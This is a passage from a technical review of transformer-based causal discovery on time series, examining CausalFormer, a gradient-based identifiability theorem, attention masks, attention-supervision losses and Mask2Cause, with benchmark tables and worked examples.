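CausalFormer has the best or joint best score in every row, but it never leads the next-best method by more than 0.05. On brain imaging, it scores 0.66 and the 2019 framework scores 0.59, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12 across the simulated brains.

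These scores look weaker beside those of graphs that anyone could draw without the data. Kong and colleagues evidently count arrows from a series to itself, since they treat arrows between different series as the scarcer kind in the fork and the v-structure. If every series has a self-arrow, a graph of self-arrows alone scores 0.75 on the fork, which is exactly DVGNN's score there, with a standard deviation of zero. A graph of every possible arrow also needs no data. According to *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025), each series in Lorenz-96 has four causes, counting itself, so 40 of the 100 possible arrows are true.

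| Data | Self-arrows only | Every possible arrow | CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Mediator | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| V-structure | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fork | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Brain imaging | about 0.65 | – | 0.66 |

On the mediator, the full graph would have beaten every method Kong and colleagues tried. CausalFormer is clearly ahead of both graphs only on Lorenz-96.

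Tuning also favoured the new method. Kong and colleagues adjusted CausalFormer to each kind of data but ran the other methods with their authors' settings. Some adjustments affect how many arrows appear. Kong and colleagues kept the top half of the score groups on the synthetic and brain data, and the top two thirds on Lorenz-96, because its graph is dense. On the brain data they switched both penalties off to encourage more arrows. For the fork and the v-structure they cut the penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ and raised the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax, from 1 to 100, because those two structures have few arrows between different series. A user with real data does not know whether the true graph is a fork or a mediator, so could not choose between these settings.

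Results from other groups do not settle how well CausalFormer performs. Huang and colleagues report F1 scores for CausalFormer and competing methods that match the original paper's to the last digit, so their table is not a second measurement. Zerkouk and colleagues retrained CausalFormer and report an F1 of 0.87 on the brain data, far above the 0.66 that its developers obtained.

Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, tested CausalFormer using its official code. On Lorenz-96, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when the system was strongly chaotic and 0.68 to 0.75 when it was less chaotic, which supports the original finding that the method copes with this system. On a linear system, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.79. On five simulated gene networks with only 21 time steps per recording, it was below chance on four, including 0.26 on one. Several rival methods also did badly on the gene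 networks, but the 2019 framework scored 0.56 to 0.65 in the published results that Muhammad and colleagues quote.

### What the read-out adds to the raw weights

The most useful experiment in the CausalFormer study keeps the forecaster and changes the read-out. Kong and colleagues ran it on the brain-imaging data.

| Scores used to draw the graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention and kernel weights | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 ± 0.18 |
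| Gradients only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 ± 0.17 |
| Relevance only | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Both, without the bias term | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.55 ± 0.18 |
| Full read-out | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |

F1 rises from 0.44 with the raw weights to 0.66 with the full read-out. This is more direct evidence against raw attention than the comparisons between methods, because those also change the forecaster. Replacing the forecaster's multiple kernels with a single one lowered F1 to 0.61, so the read-out mattered more than the kernels.

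The evidence comes from one collection of data, and the spreads are wide. Kong and colleagues applied each read-out to the same simulated brains but report only separate averages. The difference in F1 for each brain would have been more informative. The table omits the spread for relevance alone because the published standard deviations equal the means in all three columns, which looks like a misprint.

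There is good reason to expect relevance to do better than attention. In CausalFormer, as in the 2019 framework, larger kernel weights can offset a smaller attention weight without changing the forecast. Suppose one network gives rainfall an attention weight of 0.6 and a convolved value of 5, and another gives it 0.2 and 15. Rainfall contributes 3 to the forecast in both networks, and its relevance is also the same in both because relevance depends on the product of the two numbers.

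Multiplying by the gradient brings the problem back. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the value that the weight multiplies, which is 5 in the first network and 15 in the second. Rainfall's final score is therefore three times as large in the second network, although both networks make the same forecast. The multiplication raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.66 on these data, so it may help in practice, but it makes the score reflect less faithfully what the forecast depends on. Gradients alone did poorly because they measure what would happen if an attention weight grew, whether or not the network currently gives that series any weight.

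Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. The temperature was 100 on the brain data, which turns attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 into almost equal weights of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Queries and keys can grow during training to compensate, but if they did not, the raw weights probably differed too little to identify causes. The F1 score also counts self-arrows, and predicting only those would give about 0.65, so the raw weights, which scored 0.44, must have missed many self-arrows or added many false arrows. Part of the improvement could come from recovering self-arrows, and an F1 computed without them would have shown how much.

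Kong and colleagues also show the inferred graphs for one of the 28 simulated brains. CausalFormer drew two arrows from indirect causes and missed one true arrow, while cMLP, CUTS and the 2019 framework all reversed the direction of another. This is only one brain, but CausalFormer's errors are milder.

A higher F1 shows that the arrows agree better with the simulator, but none of these results shows whether the read-out is faithful to the network. Testing that would have required removing the series with high relevance and measuring whether the forecast got worse, and Kong and colleagues report no such test.

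### Delays

CausalFormer estimates delays less accurately than the older methods it outperforms at finding causal arrows. Kong and colleagues report delay accuracy for the three methods that estimate delays.

| Data | cMLP | 2019 framework | CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.20 |
| Mediator | 0.91 ± 0.12 | 0.97 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.40 |
| V-structure | 0.91 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.59 ± 0.39 |
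| Fork | 0.76 ± 0.41 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.46 ± 0.34 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.42 ± 0.18 |

Random guessing among the 16 time steps in the synthetic-data window would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so the kernel scores contain information about delays. But a user who needs to know when an effect occurs would do better with the 2019 framework.

Kong and colleagues attribute the result to CausalFormer treating all time steps in the window alike, whereas cMLP penalises older values more heavily and the 2019 framework uses dilated kernels. CausalFormer can therefore spread weight over distant steps that happen to correlate with the right one. They suggest adding a constraint or penalty on the convolution in future work.

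Their settings fit this explanation. They had cut the kernel penalty a million-fold for the fork and the v-structure, the two structures with the lowest synthetic scores. If the missing penalty is the cause, the change meant to help find arrows made the delay estimates worse. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the structures and the temperature also differed, and Lorenz-96 did worst of all with the largest penalty.

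Huang and colleagues later got about 98 to 100 per cent of delays right with another transformer that does not penalise old values either, but their window was only eight steps long, so there were fewer wrong delays to choose from. They also give CausalFormer a delay score of 0.41 on the brain data, which is hard to interpret because Kong and colleagues say this collection has no true delays. Zerkouk and colleagues found CausalFormer's delays slightly better than the 2019 framework's, 0.85 against 0.80, but their measure is lenient towards near misses.

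### Where the trace stops

Kong and colleagues describe their read-out as a complete interpretation of the transformer. It covers the layers above attention, which earlier read-outs ignored, but it treats the attention weights as given and does not trace the queries and keys that produced them. They justify this by arguing that the layers that compute the queries and keys do not combine information from different series and so can't represent causal relations.

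That is not quite right, because the attention score between two series depends on both of them, and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one series' weight lowers the others'. Suppose the valley also had a record of soil moisture, and that we ignore the target's own record. Rainfall has an attention score of 0 and a convolved value of 4. Soil moisture has a kernel of zero, so its convolved value is always 0, but its attention score is −2 when the ground is soaked and 2 when it is dry. Rainfall then gets a weight of 0.88 and contributes 3.52 to the forecast when the ground is soaked, but gets a weight of 0.12 and contributes 0.48 when it is dry. The forecast depends strongly on soil moisture, but the read-out gives soil moisture a score of zero in both cases because its weight is multiplied by a convolved value of 0.

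A more basic difficulty is that the forecast for a given hour can draw on information from later hours, and even on the value it is supposed to predict. The network computes an embedding of each series by multiplying the entire window by a matrix, then builds its queries and keys from that embedding. The attention weights for a 32-hour window therefore depend on all 32 hours, and the network uses the same weights to forecast hour 5 as hour 30. Kong and colleagues recognise that the embedding blends the time steps, so they keep it out of the convolved records, but they do not discuss what information reaches the forecast through the weights.

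The leak is limited because each weight is used for every forecast in the window. The network could still learn, for example, to put more weight on rainfall in windows where the river later rises. Its training error would then no longer measure how well the past predicts the present, which Granger's definition requires.

The linear layers after attention may leak more. They receive a table with one row per series and one column per time step, and the description suggests that they expand and then restore the time dimension. If so, the forecast for one step can use the columns for later steps, and the next column includes the value being forecast. This mixing would also shift results in time, so the position of the largest kernel score would no longer equal the delay. That might be another reason for the poor delay scores, though Kong and colleagues do not examine it.

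Muhammad and colleagues more generally criticize methods that train a network first and attribute its output afterwards. Attribution involves choices that can affect how faithfully the arrows reflect what the network learned. CausalFormer's read-out includes at least four: how much to assign to the bias, whether to multiply by gradients, whether to remove negative scores, and how many groups to keep.

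### Sea temperatures in the North Atlantic

Kong and colleagues also applied CausalFormer to surface temperatures measured at 260 places in the North Atlantic from 2013 to 2022. They divided the record into 97 steps of 38 days. A typical current there moves at about 0.3 metres per second, so water travels roughly 1,000 kilometres in one step.

On the map, many arrows point north along the North Atlantic Drift and the Norway Current, which carry warm water to higher latitudes. Around Greenland, where cold currents flow south, arrows point south. Kong and colleagues conclude that the arrows generally match the ocean currents and that this confirms the method is effective.

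The agreement makes the graph plausible, but there is no known true graph of these 260 series to score it against. Kong and colleagues compare the arrows with the currents by eye. They do not report how many arrows run against a current or show a map from another method. On a map with many arrows, some will follow any given current. They explain the patterns after the fact, attributing the more complicated one in the west to exchange with the Gulf of Mexico and the simpler one in the east to the slow Canary Current.

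Other causes could produce similar arrows. Winds and weather systems warm or cool one place after another as they cross the same ocean, and none of the 260 series records them. A seasonal cycle left in the data would also act as a hidden confounder, because the seasons affect the whole region. The record is also short for a model of this size. A network with one kernel per pair of series has 67,600 kernels, each with many weights, while the data consist of 25,220 measurements. Kong and colleagues could have tested the agreement by withholding some years, or by checking whether the delays between places grow with their distance along a current.

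## Reading gradients from a forecasting transformer

CausalFormer relies on a specially designed forecaster, and no proof supports the way it extracts causes from that forecaster. Wang and colleagues instead trained an ordinary transformer, the kind language models use, to forecast time series, and inferred the causal graph from the gradients of its forecasts. They also proved a theorem about when gradients identify causes.

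### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns the gradient of a log conditional density with respect to one past input. The conditional density, $p(x_{i,t}\mid x_{<t})$, describes how probable each possible value of series i is at time t, given the recorded past. For a source series j at delay ℓ, the theorem uses the average squared gradient:

$$H^{(\ell)}_{ji}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\log p(x_{i,t}\mid x_{<t})\right)^{2}\right]$$

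The theorem makes the usual four assumptions: no hidden process creates a false dependence, effects take at least one time step, the window covers every real delay, and real effects do not cancel exactly. It also requires the density to be reasonably smooth. Under these conditions, series j directly affects series i after ℓ steps if and only if $H^{(\ell)}_{ji}$ is greater than zero. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, so an influence that raises the target half the time and lowers it the rest still counts.

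If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², the formula simplifies to H = G/σ², where G is the average squared gradient of the best possible forecast. In the valley, the best forecast of the downstream level is $R_{t-1}+0.5\,U_{t-3}$, so G is 1 for rain one hour earlier, 0.25 for the upstream level three hours earlier, and 0 for every other input. The two positive values correspond to the two true arrows and their delays.

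### Why the theorem holds

H is zero for an input exactly when the input and the target are independent given all the other inputs. Changing that input while the others stay fixed then leaves the density the same, so the input adds no information about the target beyond what the others provide. This resembles Granger's comparison, but it covers the whole distribution of the target instead of only the forecast error.

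The assumptions connect this independence to causes. Once the forecaster has all the direct causes, an input that is not a cause can add information only through a hidden process, and the assumptions rule this out. A direct cause stays connected to its effect whatever the other inputs are, and causal faithfulness ensures the connection appears in the data.

Wang and colleagues credit Halbert White and Xun Lu with the closest earlier result. In 2010, White and Lu proved a similar equivalence between Granger causality and structural causation, but theirs allowed for exceptional cases. The new theorem uses faithfulness to exclude those cases and provides a quantity that researchers can compute from a trained model.

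The proof concerns the true distribution, so it applies to any model that fits that distribution well enough, not only to transformers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple convolutional network, the graphs were about as accurate in many settings.

The proof requires that each input can vary while the others stay fixed, which is impossible when one record is an exact function of another. Suppose input b is always twice input a. The forecasts b and 2b − 2a then agree on all possible data, so training does not favor either, but their gradients with respect to a are 0 and −2. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tested four gradient methods on two models that differed in this way. All four gave the redundant input a score of zero in one model and between 0.20 and 0.25 in the other. Analysts can delete exact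 duplicates, but slowly changing records cause a milder version of the problem, because each hour's value almost determines the next.

### From the theorem to a graph

Nobody knows the theorem's distribution exactly, so Wang and colleagues train a transformer with one or four layers to estimate it. Each measurement in the window is a separate input, so ten series with a five-step window give 50 inputs. The network learns to forecast from histories of every length up to the full window, normally without a penalty that favours sparse graphs.

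They train it to minimise mean squared error, so it learns to predict only the average of the next value. The read-out therefore estimates G instead of H, and misses causes that affect only the spread. For example, wind might make waves that scatter a gauge's readings without changing their average. H would be positive for wind, but G would be zero. Muhammad and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which every cause affected only the variance of its target. A transformer trained on squared error had an AUROC of 0.521, about chance, while a version that also forecast the variance scored 1.000. Their read-out does not use gradients, but the failure comes from the training objective, so it should affect gradients too.

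Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so Wang and colleagues use relevance propagation, which CausalFormer also adapts. In their version, an input's relevance is its value multiplied by a modified gradient, and its score is the average absolute relevance. Value times gradient ranks the inputs in the same order as G when the forecast is linear and the inputs are standardised Gaussians, but the order can differ when the forecast is nonlinear. For example, if the forecast is 2.2a + b², where a and b are independent standard Gaussian inputs, G is 4.84 for a and 4 for b, so a ranks first. But the average absolute value of input times gradient is 1.76 for a and 2 for b, so b ranks first.

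Wang and colleagues checked the relevance scores by shifting each input one standard deviation and measuring how much the forecast changed. The changes correlated strongly with relevance, especially where the network had learned the causal graph well. This result is direct evidence, which the CausalFormer study did not provide, that the scores are faithful to the network.

A trained network almost never gives an input a score of exactly zero, so applying the theorem's rule would produce nearly every possible arrow. Wang and colleagues instead keep the k inputs with the highest scores for each target. They set k to 3, the expected number of causes per series in their simulations. A user with real data would not know this number.

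The choice of k matters a lot on the basic linear test. The test has ten series, so the rule draws 30 arrows with k = 3. Precision was 0.91 and recall was 1.00, so the true graphs had about 27 arrows and the method found them all. The network ranked every true cause among its target's top three, and all the errors came from the cut-off. With an equally good ranking, F1 would have been at most 0.54 for k = 1 and 0.71 for k = 5, compared with 0.95 for k = 3.

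Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every input with more than an equal share of the relevance, but precision fell as the window grew longer. They suggest choosing the highest-ranked arrows across the whole graph when series differ in their number of causes.

### Accuracy on simulated data

Wang and colleagues varied one property of the simulated data at a time. They used records of 50,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, ran each method with three random seeds and stopped any run that reached six hours. The competing methods included PCMCI, the 2019 framework, and two methods that fit linear equations, VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS. The table gives F1 on the lagged graph, with ten series per row unless otherwise noted.

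| Data | Transformer | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI | 2019 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Linear, delays up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Monotonic curves | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Small neural networks, added noise | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
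| Small neural networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Two linear regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Ten linear regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The transformer averaged an F1 of 0.62 across all the experiments, compared with 0.37 for the best competing method. But on ordinary linear data, VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS do about as well as the transformer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods reach good accuracy efficiently in these simple cases.

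The transformer's clearest lead is on nonlinear data with many series. With ten nonlinear series, PCMCI is close behind on two kinds of data and slightly ahead on the third, although it used a linear test. PCMCI's low scores on large linear systems come entirely from false arrows. With 100 series, it found every true arrow, but only a tenth of the arrows it drew were true. It keeps every link that passes a significance test, whereas the transformer was given a rough number to keep. Keeping only PCMCI's three strongest links per target would have made the comparison fairer.

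Some of the results for long delays are doubtful. VAR-LiNGAM's F1 falls from 0.96 with delays of up to 10 steps to 0.00 with delays of up to 25. The data had at least 50,000 steps to estimate 250 coefficients per equation, so this looks more like a numerical failure than a limit of linear models. DYNOTEARS, PCMCI and both Granger tests also each have exactly the same scores on the linear and nonlinear versions of these data. At least one set of scores is probably a copying error, so the nonlinear comparison is unreliable.

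In the tests with changing regimes, the record consists of segments with different causal graphs. The competing methods are at a disadvantage because they assume one graph for the whole record. With two linear regimes, the transformer's F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 steps to 0.79 with a million. With ten regimes, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. The transformer needed much less data when each new regime changed only a few arrows of the graph, probably a more realistic case. Including the regime's number as an input also helped.

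Even the shortest of these records would take more than five years to collect at one reading per hour. Wang and colleagues therefore used a simpler transformer for the CausalTime benchmark, whose series come from networks fitted to real recordings. This transformer had one layer, one attention head and a sparsity penalty on its gradients. Its AUROC was 0.87 on air quality, 0.70 on traffic and 0.72 on medical data. Extracting the graph from a two-layer perceptron's gradients in the same way gave 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. The perceptron did better on two of the three data sets, which supports the view that the theorem is not specific to transformers.

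Pretraining might reduce the need for data. Wang and colleagues applied the same read-out to Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many time series. Without further training, it forecast three linear data sets fairly well but gave inaccurate graphs. Fine-tuning improved both the forecasts and the graphs. Chronos-2 had no good way to distinguish the variables, and adding even random labels for them made the graphs more accurate.

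### Attention in shallow and deep transformers

Wang and colleagues also drew graphs from raw attention scores and compared them with graphs from relevance. In one-layer transformers, attention recovered the causal graph fairly well and largely agreed with relevance. In four-layer transformers, attention revealed little about the graph, but relevance still worked. These deeper transformers recovered nonlinear and long-delay relations more accurately than the shallow ones. The paper shows these results only as plots.

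Extra layers make the network more accurate by helping it represent a complicated system, but they also mix the items to which attention assigns weights, which makes those weights harder to interpret. A user can keep attention readable by choosing a shallower network, but that network does worse on difficult data. Explaining the deeper network requires a read-out that follows the whole computation.

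The comparison keeps the task and network type the same, but it covers only two depths and one transformer design, which treats every measurement as a separate item. The benefit of depth also depends on having enough data, since the authors chose a single layer for CausalTime.

### A faithful explanation of a false cause

As with the linear forecast in the valley without a rain gauge, relevance can be faithful and still give a false arrow. Suppose that gusts of wind, U, reach weather station Y after one hour and station X after two, and that nobody records the gusts themselves:

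$$Y_t=U_{t-1}+\varepsilon^Y_t,\qquad X_t=U_{t-2}+\varepsilon^X_t$$

The gusts and the noise terms are all independent, from each other and from hour to hour, with variance 1. The gust that reaches X now reached Y an hour ago, so $Y_{t-1}=U_{t-2}+\varepsilon^Y_{t-1}$. No other past reading contains information about that gust. The covariance of $X_t$ and $Y_{t-1}$ is 1 and the variance of $Y_{t-1}$ is 2, so the best linear forecast is

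$$\hat X_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,Y_{t-1}.$$

The forecast reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5. Its gradient with respect to $Y_{t-1}$ is 0.5, so G is 0.25. If the noise and gusts are Gaussian, H is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. G and H are both positive, so the theorem's rule gives an arrow from Y to X with a delay of one hour. But station Y does not affect station X, so sheltering Y from the wind would not change the readings at X.

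The explanation describes the network accurately but gets the causal structure of the world wrong. More data would bring the estimate of G closer to 0.25, not zero. Changing the input would not expose the error either, because the forecast does rise by half a unit when $Y_{t-1}$ rises by one.

The example violates the theorem's assumption about hidden processes, so it does not show that the theorem is wrong. The unrecorded gust affects X and is also related to the earlier reading at Y, which does not cause X. If each gust reached both stations in the same hour, the assumption would hold. Earlier readings at Y would contain no information about the current gust, so G would be zero and there would be no false arrow.

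Wang and colleagues tested the effect of hidden variables on simulated linear data.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1, transformer | F1, DYNOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links when variables are missing. The conclusion is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The true graphs had an average of about 27 arrows with no variables hidden and about 13.3 with ten hidden, but the method always drew 30, three for each of the ten targets. With ten hidden, even a perfect ranking of the inputs would have had a precision of 13.3/30, or about 0.44, which is what the table shows. The extra arrows might come from hidden common causes, or they might appear only because the method had to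 draw three per target.

Muhammad and colleagues found that hidden confounding raised the scores between the affected series in linear data but had little effect in Lorenz-96 data.

### Repair by a later statistical test

To correct for hidden variables, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes. L-PCMCI tests which series are independent and can attribute a link to a hidden cause instead of drawing an arrow. It normally searches a very large number of possibilities, but here it considers only the links the transformer proposed. Wang and colleagues report that the combination was much more accurate than the transformer alone, but give no figures in the text.

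An extra record shows how independence tests can help. Suppose a local breeze Z, which someone does record, affects only station Y, so that $Y_t=U_{t-1}+Z_{t-1}+\varepsilon^Y_t$. The best forecast of X becomes

$$\hat X_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,Y_{t-1}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,Z_{t-2},$$

because subtracting the breeze from Y gives a better estimate of the gust. The gradients now give two false arrows, one from Y and one from Z. But Z and X are unrelated when a test compares them without Y, so the arrow from Z to X can be removed. If Y really affected X, the breeze would reach X through Y, and Z and X would be correlated. Since they are not, and X's later readings cannot affect Y's earlier ones, a hidden common cause must explain the link between Y and X.

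If the data are Gaussian, no statistical test could identify the hidden cause without the record of Z, because a system in which Y drives X with a coefficient of ½ and a noise variance of 1.5 would produce the same distribution. The repair therefore depends on having other informative records. It also can't recover a true cause that the transformer left out, because L-PCMCI considers only the proposed links.

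Effects within a single time step can also produce false arrows. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which PCMCI+ starts from the transformer's graph plus every possible link within one step and removes any links that fail its tests.

*LUCID* (Fesanghary, 2026) proposes reducing the confounding before searching for causes. It first estimates from the data whether a few hidden factors affect most of the series. If they do, it weakens the variation they explain and then applies an existing discovery method. Fesanghary reports consistent improvements with three such methods. But the arrows LUCID recovers this way run within a single time step, so the results do not show that it would remove a delayed false arrow like the one from Y to X.

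### Excluding links that users know to be false

Huang and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that lets users exclude, before training, any links they know are impossible, such as one from a downstream river to an upstream one. It also uses gradients to find causes, but estimates the gradients numerically, by raising and lowering each input slightly and measuring the difference in the forecast.

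They average the differences over the training data and divide by the largest result for each target. Any series whose highest score is at least 0.15 counts as a cause, and the position of that score gives the delay. The number of causes can therefore vary between targets, although every target gets at least one.

As described, this procedure averages signed differences, so positive and negative effects can cancel. If a forecast depends on the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, the average gradient is zero however strong the dependence is. The average squared gradient in Wang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem.

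The method's F1 was 0.80 to 0.87 on the four small structures, 0.84 on Lorenz-96 and 0.80 on the simulated brain data. Unlike CausalFormer, it always scored higher than the graphs anyone could draw without data. The lead was only 0.03 on the mediator structure but 0.27 on Lorenz-96. The method also used the same threshold throughout, whereas CausalFormer's settings varied with the type of data.

The user excludes a link by setting the corresponding entry of an attention mask to zero. This would not be enough in an ordinary transformer with several layers. If the mask stopped the upstream forecast from attending to the downstream record, the rainfall item could still take in downstream information in the first layer and pass it to the upstream forecast in the second.

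Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving each series two roles, as a source and as a target. Targets can attend to permitted sources, but sources cannot attend to one another, and neither can targets. Each source item therefore contains only its own series' history, no matter how many layers the network has.

The published formula, however, does not fully block a link. The mask, like CausalFormer's, multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, so an excluded source still gets some weight. According to the text, excluded sources receive no attention, so the code may differ from the formula. None of the reported experiments tests the masks.

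Even a mask that works perfectly removes only the links that the user lists. Suppose a third weather station, W, is hit by the same unrecorded gusts at the same time as Y, with its own independent noise. The best forecast of X puts a weight of one third on the last reading from each of Y and W. If the user excludes the link from Y, the best forecast relies on W alone, with a weight of one half. The graph loses one false arrow, but the squared gradient for the other, from W to X, rises from 0.11 to 0.25.

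## Training attention so that it carries the causal claim

Muhammad and colleagues let the network learn its mask during training instead of asking users to list impossible links, and they report the learned mask as the causal graph. If that works, nobody has to interpret the attention afterwards. An earlier design, from 2018, had a similar aim but added a term to the training loss to pull each attention weight towards a measured value.

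### A loss that ties attention to measured contribution

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, started from the observation that ordinary training gives attention weights no incentive to match the importance of the inputs. Their network, the Attentive Mixture of Experts, has a small separate network, called an expert, for each feature. A feature can be a single number or a group of related records. Expert i receives only feature i and produces a contribution $c_i$. Gating networks receive the internal states of all the experts and compute the attention weights $a_i$, which are positive and add up to 1. The prediction is the weighted sum

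$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,c_i .$$

During training, a set of auxiliary predictors measures how much each feature helps. One of them uses the internal states of all the experts and has an error ε. Each of the others leaves out one expert, and the predictor without expert i has an error $\varepsilon_{-i}$. The rise in error from leaving out a feature, divided by the sum of all the rises, gives the weight that the feature ought to have:

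$$\omega_i=\frac{\varepsilon_{-i}-\varepsilon}{\sum_j(\varepsilon_{-j}-\varepsilon)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,a).$$

The KL divergence, averaged over the training examples, is zero when the attention weights equal the target weights. α controls how much this agreement counts relative to the accuracy of the prediction. The measurement applies Granger's comparison of two forecast errors to one prediction at a time.

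Suppose a network forecasts a river level from three features, and the auxiliary predictor that uses all of them has an error of 1.0.

| Feature | Error without it | Rise in error | Target weight | Attention, early in training | Attention, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Soil moisture | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Temperature | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

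The divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.04 as attention moves from temperature to rainfall. With α = 0.04, this shift lowers the total loss unless it raises the main loss by more than 0.023. The added term can therefore make the forecast less accurate.

### Results and cost in accuracy

Schwab and colleagues measured that loss of accuracy on two tasks. In one, the networks forecast the next month's demand for prescription items in England from six groups of features, including past demand, weather and online searches. In the other, they used the activity of 100 genes to identify which of five cancers a tumour was. The table gives the percentage error in the forecasts and the percentage of wrong cancer labels.

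| Task | Ordinary feedforward network | Mixture, α = 0 | Mixture with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription demand | 32.87 | 33.08 | 33.85 |
| Cancer type | 1.10 | 4.86 | 2.16 |

On prescriptions, the architecture worsened the result by 0.21 percentage points and the added loss worsened it by another 0.77. The result was still better than ARIMA's 34.98, a classical statistical forecast that used only past demand. On the cancer data, the attention had collapsed onto a single gene for each cancer without the added loss. Adding the loss made the mixture more accurate, but it still made about twice as many errors as the ordinary network.

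The added loss changed the weights as intended. On medical practices that the network had not seen in training, the squared correlation between attention and the target weights was 0.84, compared with 0.19 when α was zero. Results from text classifiers in 2019 had suggested that attention is more trustworthy when each weighted item contains information from only one input. Every expert here meets that condition, but it was evidently not enough to make attention match the target weights when α was zero.

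Schwab and colleagues erased the 10% of pixels that received the most attention from images of a handwritten 8 and measured how far the classifier's answer moved towards 3. The effect was comparable to erasing the pixels ranked highest by SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution by altering the inputs many times. SHAP took 982 seconds of processor time for 100 images, while the mixture took 3 seconds.

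None of these tasks has a known causal graph. The closest substitute was a literature search, which found support for all ten of the gene-cancer links that the mixture ranked highest, compared with two of ten without the added loss. A random forest, a standard method without attention, also got ten out of ten. The links are associations that help to tell tumours apart, and because each of the five cancers arises in a different organ, a gene could rank highly just by marking the organ.

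### What the trained weights are faithful to

Schwab and colleagues argue that attention can safely be read as importance in their design, because a contribution can gain influence only through a larger attention weight. But the expert can also increase a contribution's influence by making the contribution itself larger, which is why the attention scores of the 2019 framework were arbitrary. The added loss removes this arbitrariness by setting a target for the weights, but that target comes from the auxiliary predictors, which do not make the network's forecast.

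A variable can also affect the forecast through the gating networks, which receive the states of all the experts. Soil moisture, for example, can change the weight on rainfall even if its own contribution is zero.

Redundant features get misleading target weights. Suppose two of the three features are rain gauges with identical readings and the third is temperature. Leaving out either gauge does not raise the error, because the other provides the same readings, but leaving out temperature raises it by 0.1. The target weights are then 0, 0 and 1, so the loss favours putting all the attention on temperature, although rain matters far more.

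The follow-up, *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019), drops the special architecture. It takes any trained model, masks one feature at a time with zero or the feature's average, and records how much the model's error rises. A second network then learns to predict these increases so it can explain new cases quickly. Because the measurements come from the model itself, there is no longer a mismatch with the auxiliary predictors. The scores still measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, so a feature that changes the output without making it more accurate is given no importance.

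Schwab and Karlen claim that their explanations are causal only with respect to the model's output, and make no claim about what causes what in the world. Granger's definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before effects. Observational data cannot in general confirm these assumptions, but both hold by construction for a deterministic model, because nothing except its inputs affects its output.

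### One matrix as both gate and graph

Muhammad and colleagues want the graph to describe the world, under the usual assumptions. Their network, Mask2Cause, is a transformer that forecasts all N series together. It converts the recent history of each series into a single item, so ten series give ten items however long the window is. Outside attention, the network processes each item separately, so information can pass from one series to another only through attention.

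A learned matrix $\hat A$ gates that passage. Its entry $\hat A_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls the influence of series j on series i. The network adds the logarithm of the gate to the usual attention score:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\log(\hat A_{ij}+\delta),$$

where δ is a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero. The softmax turns the sum into a product, so the gate multiplies the weight that series j would otherwise have had before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A gate of 0.1 on the first item reduces its weight to 0.17, and a gate of zero removes it almost entirely, which CausalFormer's mask cannot do.

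All layers and all attention heads share the same matrix. Training minimises the forecasting loss plus a penalty on open gates:

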